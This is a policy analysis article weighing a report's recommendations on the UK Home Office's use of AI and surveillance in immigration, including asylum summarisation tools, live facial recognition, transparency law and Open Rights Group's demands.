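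The Home Office isn't planning its own independent audit, according to Electronic Immigration Network. The information regulator is already investigating the department's refusal to tell ORG how staff use the two tools and what training they received. ORG and Public Law Project have also sent the regulator their findings.

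## What does the report recommend, and what would it change?

Chiusi's most concrete proposals are to ban mass live surveillance of public spaces, check high-risk tools before deployment, and reform transparency law. Parliament could enact all three once it had settled some definitions. His calls to reject techno-solutionism and challenge anti-immigration politics are political positions. None of his five recommendations would by itself stop the Home Office using Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) or Asylum Policy Search (APS), which ORG separately wants it to suspend.

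| Recommendation | Who could act | Systems affected most | Concrete enough to enact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject techno-solutionism | Ministers | Any system that ministers reconsidered | No, a political position |
| Fill regulatory gaps | Parliament and a regulator | Live facial recognition; facial age estimation | Yes, once Parliament defines the terms |
| Strengthen transparency | Parliament; the Home Office for the register | All ten, though it would stop none | Yes |
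| Curb corporate influence and reclaim digital sovereignty | Ministers and government buyers | ACS, APS, the towers, drones, facial age estimation | Partly |
| Avoid "reverse solutionism" | Campaigners, MPs and voters | None directly | No, a political position |

### Rejecting techno-solutionism

Chiusi wants the government to put people ahead of "their data-driven reduction". His argument runs roughly like this:

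1. Migration is a complex human phenomenon, not a technical fault.
2. Successive governments have treated it as a permanent emergency for algorithms to solve.
3. A technical fix can't solve a problem that isn't technical, so AI won't fix the immigration system.
4. Trying anyway does harm, because it criminalises migrants and makes an automated hostile environment seem normal.

Few people would deny that migration is a human phenomenon, but the claim that governments see it as a purely technical problem is easier to dispute. If the UK government saw it that way, it wouldn't have needed legal changes to asylum, such as limiting refugees' permission to stay to 30 months, which are among the biggest recent ones. According to Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI*, the government does claim that AI could help save £45 billion to £87 billion a year across the public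 sector, but that claim is about costs, not about solving migration.

Also, even if AI won't fix the system, the Home Office might still have good reason to use it. If APS reliably found the right country note in half the time, it would be useful even though it couldn't solve migration. Chiusi could reply that a tool makes it easier to leave the real problem alone. A department that has bought software to summarise interviews may feel less pressure to stop caseworkers from cutting those interviews short.

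Evidence could count against parts of the argument. In Open Rights Group's press release, Chiusi writes that the promise of AI "has only translated into the automation of the Hostile Environment". That would be contradicted if a trial found that caseworkers using ACS wrongly refused fewer people than those working without it. The charge of techno-solutionism would also fail for any tool that officials chose after fairly comparing it with hiring more staff. But no trial could show whether migration is an emergency, because that is partly a value judgement.

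Some campaigners' versions of the argument condemn useful tools along with harmful ones. *AI Action Summit*, by the digital rights organisation Access Now, calls for a halt to EUMigraTool, software for forecasting migration to the EU. Access Now analyst Caterina Rodelli says it is "not possible to predict migration without risking fundamental rights". To prevent forecasts from helping a government close a route before refugees arrive, Access Now would give up forecasts that could help a city prepare beds for them.

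Chiusi's position is milder. He wants evidence that AI works for migrants and the immigration system, and then a democratic decision on whether to use it. A useful tool could pass that test, so his argument is strongest against buying technology for a bad reason, and each tool still has to be judged on its results.

The home secretary could make this a rule by requiring officials to compare every proposed tool with a non-technical alternative. The comparison would cost little. If it led the Home Office to drop both asylum tools, the department would need about 50 more caseworkers to make up for the hour per case that the tools appeared to save in pilots. Assuming each caseworker costs £50,000 a year, they would cost £2.5 million a year in total, less than 0.1% of what the Home Office spends on asylum.

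### A ban on mass live surveillance

Chiusi calls mass live surveillance of public spaces "undemocratic" and wants it banned. Of his ten systems, the ban would most obviously apply to live facial recognition. According to the Home Office's *Operation Centron DPIA*, the facial recognition vans capture images of everyone who walks through a designated zone and extract a biometric template, the numbers that describe a face.

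The effect of a ban would depend largely on its wording. The EU's restrictions on police use don't cover border control areas, so a ban copied from them could leave the cameras at Holyhead running. A ban on identifying people by their faces wouldn't affect a tower used to spot dinghies, but a broader ban on "surveillance" might, and could remove equipment that helps rescuers.

Parliament has good reason to examine live facial recognition even if it decides against a ban, because no Act deals specifically with the technology. The Home Office's *IE LFR Legal Mandate* states that Immigration Enforcement relies on "implied powers" from the Immigration Act 1971.

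The Home Office has also allowed itself to use facial recognition more widely. Its *Immigration Enforcement* page describes the technology as primarily a "precision tactic" for finding people who return in breach of deportation orders. But a policy updated on 8 October 2026 also covers administrative enforcement, which deals with immigration breaches outside the criminal law, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Officers need a specific justification and a restricted watchlist, and they can't act on an alert alone.

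Jake Hurfurt of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch considers this fundamentally different from looking for criminal suspects. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in the UK, points to past errors in eVisas, the online records of immigration status. She warns that officers could stop the wrong people if the Home Office builds watchlists from the same databases.

Narita is concerned about correct matches to records that are wrong. Suppose a woman has permission to stay, but her record shows that it has expired. The software recognises her correctly, and an officer who compares the two pictures will agree that they show the same person, so the safeguard against false matches would not protect her. Officers would have to check the record itself before stopping her. A ban would remove the risk.

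The best evidence against a complete ban comes from policing. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* credits live facial recognition with 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025, for offences including rape and domestic abuse. Officers might have caught some of those people without it, but probably not all. Chiusi's best reply is that these arrests are weak evidence about ports, where the trials found two people among more than 10,000. Parliament could ban immigration officers from using the technology and deal with the police separately. Judging by the trials, the Home Office would lose very few matches.

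A regulator could also control the cameras without a ban. Gikay (2026), in a response to the Home Office's consultation, proposes independent authorisation for the deployments that need most scrutiny, an independent oversight body and a single place for complaints. Such a body could have allowed the Holyhead trials on condition that the Home Office measured how many people the cameras missed. The cameras have produced two correct alerts and no false ones so far, so conditional approval seems more proportionate than a permanent ban. It wouldn't satisfy anyone who objects to scanning thousands of innocent people, however accurate the software is.

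### Checks before deployment

Chiusi also wants strict regulation of high-risk uses before they go live. ORG had already published a more detailed plan for this. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the group, proposes eight reforms, five of which concern how the government approves and monitors its tools:

| Measure | How it would work | Where it could apply |
|---|---|---|
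| Impact assessment before deployment | Covers equality, data protection and the human rights at stake | Facial age estimation, before its 2027 launch |
| Authorisation for a specific use | A new use needs a new approval | Live facial recognition, when it moves into administrative enforcement |
| Sunset clause | Approval for a high-risk system expires | ACS, if a regulator classed it as high-risk |
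| Regular audits | Experts examine the system while it is in use | APS, which has no published error rate |
| Compulsory incident reports | Departments report failures | A refusal that cites a document that doesn't exist |

*The examples in the last column are illustrations, not Mackenzie-Gray Scott's.*

These measures are specific enough to put in a bill, though Parliament would have to decide what counts as high-risk. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed a similar system of prior approval.

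Caseworkers already use ACS and APS, so such a law would not cover either tool if it applied only to new ones. To cover them, Parliament would have to give the Home Office a deadline to get existing tools approved.

A law on "AI" might also not cover the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool, because it apparently runs on fixed rules. A definition based on how a tool affects people would cover it.

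The timing of the asylum pilots weakens one objection ministers could raise, that approval would delay tools that help people get decisions sooner. The ACS pilot ended in October 2024 and the full rollout came in April 2026, so a regulator would have had about 18 months to review the tool. For APS, the gap was at least six months. Staffing would be a bigger burden than delay, because the regulator would need enough technical staff to do more than read the Home Office's own paperwork.

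Campaigners have sought this combination of bans and regulation before. Privacy International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* records that the group and 192 organisations asked the EU to prohibit some migration uses and treat more of the others as high-risk. A joint statement listed on Access Now's *AI Act* page in March 2024 concluded that the law had failed to protect migrants. A British bill could easily acquire exceptions like those in the EU law. To prevent this, ORG and other signatories wrote to the prime minister calling for an AI Bill without exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights (Open Rights Group, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, 2026).

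### Transparency

Chiusi wants to strengthen freedom of information (FOI) law and define national security more narrowly. He also calls for a "robust public register" of the AI that public bodies use. Only Parliament can change the FOI Act, but the Home Office could add its tools to the existing register now.

A narrower definition of national security would probably change the least, because the Home Office relied mostly on other grounds in the known rulings on these systems. It might help people who ask about Cerberus, but it wouldn't make the Home Office release the IPIC rules or the ACS prompts.

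Raising the cost limit could help more. Of the ten requests behind ORG's work on the asylum tools, the Home Office refused five because of cost. If Parliament doubled the limit to 48 hours of staff time, answering all five would take officials at most 240 hours. That is modest work for a department of this size, although many other requesters would use the higher limit too.

A robust register would need a legal duty to file a record before a tool goes live, and a requirement to include the tool's error rate. Without error rates, the Home Office could fill in every record and still reveal little about how well its tools work. Even a complete record doesn't fix a bad tool, and the charity Glitch makes a related complaint in *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*, regretting that a parliamentary committee called only for better transparency records.

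The usual objection to disclosure is that it helps people evade controls. That is a reason to withhold IPIC's rules or a tower's blind spots, but it is not a reason to withhold an error rate.

FOI reform also wouldn't let asylum applicants see their own AI summaries, because people request their own data under data protection law. The obstacle in that law is the immigration exemption, which the Home Office used in over 70% of data access requests in 2020, according to documents described on Open Rights Group's *Migrant Digital Justice* page. The government has since had to amend the exemption. A clear right to see the summary would still do more for an individual applicant than a better FOI law.

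### Corporate influence and digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty means a country's control over the technology it depends on. As Chiusi summarises it, this recommendation sets an aim but no mechanism for achieving it, though ORG has suggested mechanisms elsewhere. In June 2026, for example, it urged MPs to support a change to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill obliging ministers to draw up a strategy for digital sovereignty. Such a duty is easy to enact, but it doesn't oblige anyone to replace a supplier.

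Mackenzie-Gray Scott recommends that government buyers avoid being locked in to one supplier, give clear reasons for each contract award, and use open-source alternatives to companies' own systems. He reports about 1,500 public sector AI contracts worth £3.35 billion.

With an open-source model, ACS would no longer depend on when Microsoft retires its models. Researchers could also run the same model, though they would still need the prompt to reproduce the summaries. ORG describes open-source tools as cheaper, but they may not be once the Home Office has paid for hardware and specialists. Replacing the Channel towers would be far more expensive than replacing the ACS model and could leave gaps in coverage.

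This recommendation would not affect IPIC or the marriage tool, which the Home Office built or trained itself. Both illustrate the main weakness of sovereignty as a remedy, since a British system can be just as secretive or unfair as a foreign one. Good contracts can't replace regulation either. The University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI* describes research that found procurement alone can't ensure that public bodies adopt trustworthy AI.

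The best case for sovereignty is the narrower one that a department which controls its data and can change supplier is better able to act when an audit finds a fault. Contract terms can provide much of that control without requiring the supplier to be British.

### Avoiding "reverse solutionism"

Chiusi asks critics to make their case against AI part of a wider challenge to "prejudicial, ideologically driven anti-immigration politics". This is meant to avoid reverse solutionism, which appears to be the mistake of expecting the immigration system to become fair once the AI is fixed or removed, much as techno-solutionists expect AI to fix the system.

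The Home Office's history supports him. Theresa May started the hostile environment without any of these tools. Immigration officers have wrongly classed hundreds of children as adults based on their appearance, and caseworkers made poor decisions long before they had AI summaries. These problems would remain if the Home Office deleted all ten systems.

Other groups have made similar arguments. In 2021 European Digital Rights, an alliance of campaign groups, objected to treating "debiasing" (removing bias from algorithms and data) as the answer to discrimination. It argued that this gives technology companies more power and that governments should tackle root causes, according to Biometric Update's *AI skeptics to lawmakers*. Writing about welfare, Glitch warns that getting officials to admit that a system is biased can end debate about whether to use it at all.

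If critics of facial age estimation complain only that it is less accurate for African teenagers, the Home Office could collect more photographs of African teenagers and declare the problem solved. The critics would then have little left to say about how the department treats people whom officers class as adults.

But joining the two causes makes it harder to win support for transparency. Someone who favours strict immigration control may still want accurate interview summaries, a published error rate and a proper audit. They could support most of Chiusi's transparency proposals, but would be less likely to do so as part of a campaign against anti-immigration politics. Campaigners can ask Parliament for audits on grounds that most MPs accept and argue about migration policy separately. This would serve applicants better than holding back a popular reform until the larger argument is won.

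Chiusi writes that AI can become "a tool of humanitarian assistance", but only after critics have taken on the wider politics. That condition seems too strict. Software that directs a lifeboat to a sinking dinghy helps the people on board whatever the government thinks of them, and translation software could help a new arrival explain an injury to a doctor today. Chiusi's point is stronger for data that officials can reuse. They could later use the images that guided a rescue to help prosecute a passenger, and whether they do depends on policy.

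### Are ORG's demands consistent?

ORG's briefing of 12 October is much narrower than Chiusi's report. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to:

1. suspend both asylum tools and introduce "mitigation measures" for the applicants affected
2. commission an independent audit of the tools' accuracy in live use and publish the findings
3. ask the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) to inspect the tools
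4. use no AI in asylum decisions without proper consultation and compliance with the law and human rights principles

Ministers could do all of this without a new law. Mitigation is the vaguest demand, but one way to meet it would be to reread the transcripts of people refused since ACS went live. If refusals had continued at the rate of the year to June 2026, the Home Office would have refused about 34,000 people between late April and mid-October. At 72 minutes per transcript, rereading them would take about 25 caseworkers one year. This is probably an overestimate, because monthly decisions fell after April and one refusal can cover a family.

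The main objection to suspension is that it would slow a system in which people already wait months. The Home Office could limit the delay by auditing ACS quickly, or by letting caseworkers see a summary only after they have read the transcript. The second option would reduce the risk from omissions, but it would remove most of the time the summaries save.

ORG's campaign goes further. In *Ban AI tools in asylum decision making*, the group asks supporters to write to their MPs opposing ACS and APS, and argues that AI should not change information used in asylum decisions. Its September 2026 petition, *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI*, calls for a wider set of bans, covering AI that makes decisions about asylum, immigration, welfare or policing, is claimed to predict crime, or captures faces en masse. The group wants other uses regulated.

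| | Chiusi's report | Demands of 12 October | Ban campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | AI across immigration and the border | ACS and APS | ACS and APS |
| What should happen | Ban some uses and regulate high-risk ones before deployment | Suspend both tools, then audit and inspect them | Stop using both tools |
| Could an improved tool return? | Apparently, with good evidence and democratic approval | Apparently, after consultation and legal compliance | Not on the campaign's main argument |

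The three positions rest on the same view of what is wrong now, and a suspension would be a step towards any of them. They differ over what should happen if the tools improve. An audit is of little use if no result could bring ACS back. The campaign page adds to the confusion because its case rests partly on faults that the Home Office could fix, such as the 9% of pilot summaries that specialists removed and the failure to tell applicants. Sara Alsherif, who runs ORG's migrant programme, takes a fourth position in Open Rights Group's press release, where she calls for strict regulation to prevent a "wider rollout".

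The law proposed in the petition would ban AI from making immigration decisions, but it could leave ACS, APS and IPIC untouched, because the Home Office maintains that caseworkers make every asylum decision and that IPIC only makes recommendations. To stop these tools, Parliament would have to ban AI that informs decisions, which might also cover an ordinary search engine if it used a language model to rank country reports.

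ORG could make its positions consistent by calling for a ban on each tool until it passes an independent audit, and by stating what the tool must achieve to pass. For ACS, the requirements might include a maximum rate of missing facts, and proof that caseworkers notice the remaining omissions. If ORG believes no result would be good enough, it should stop implying that an audit could settle whether a tool should be used.
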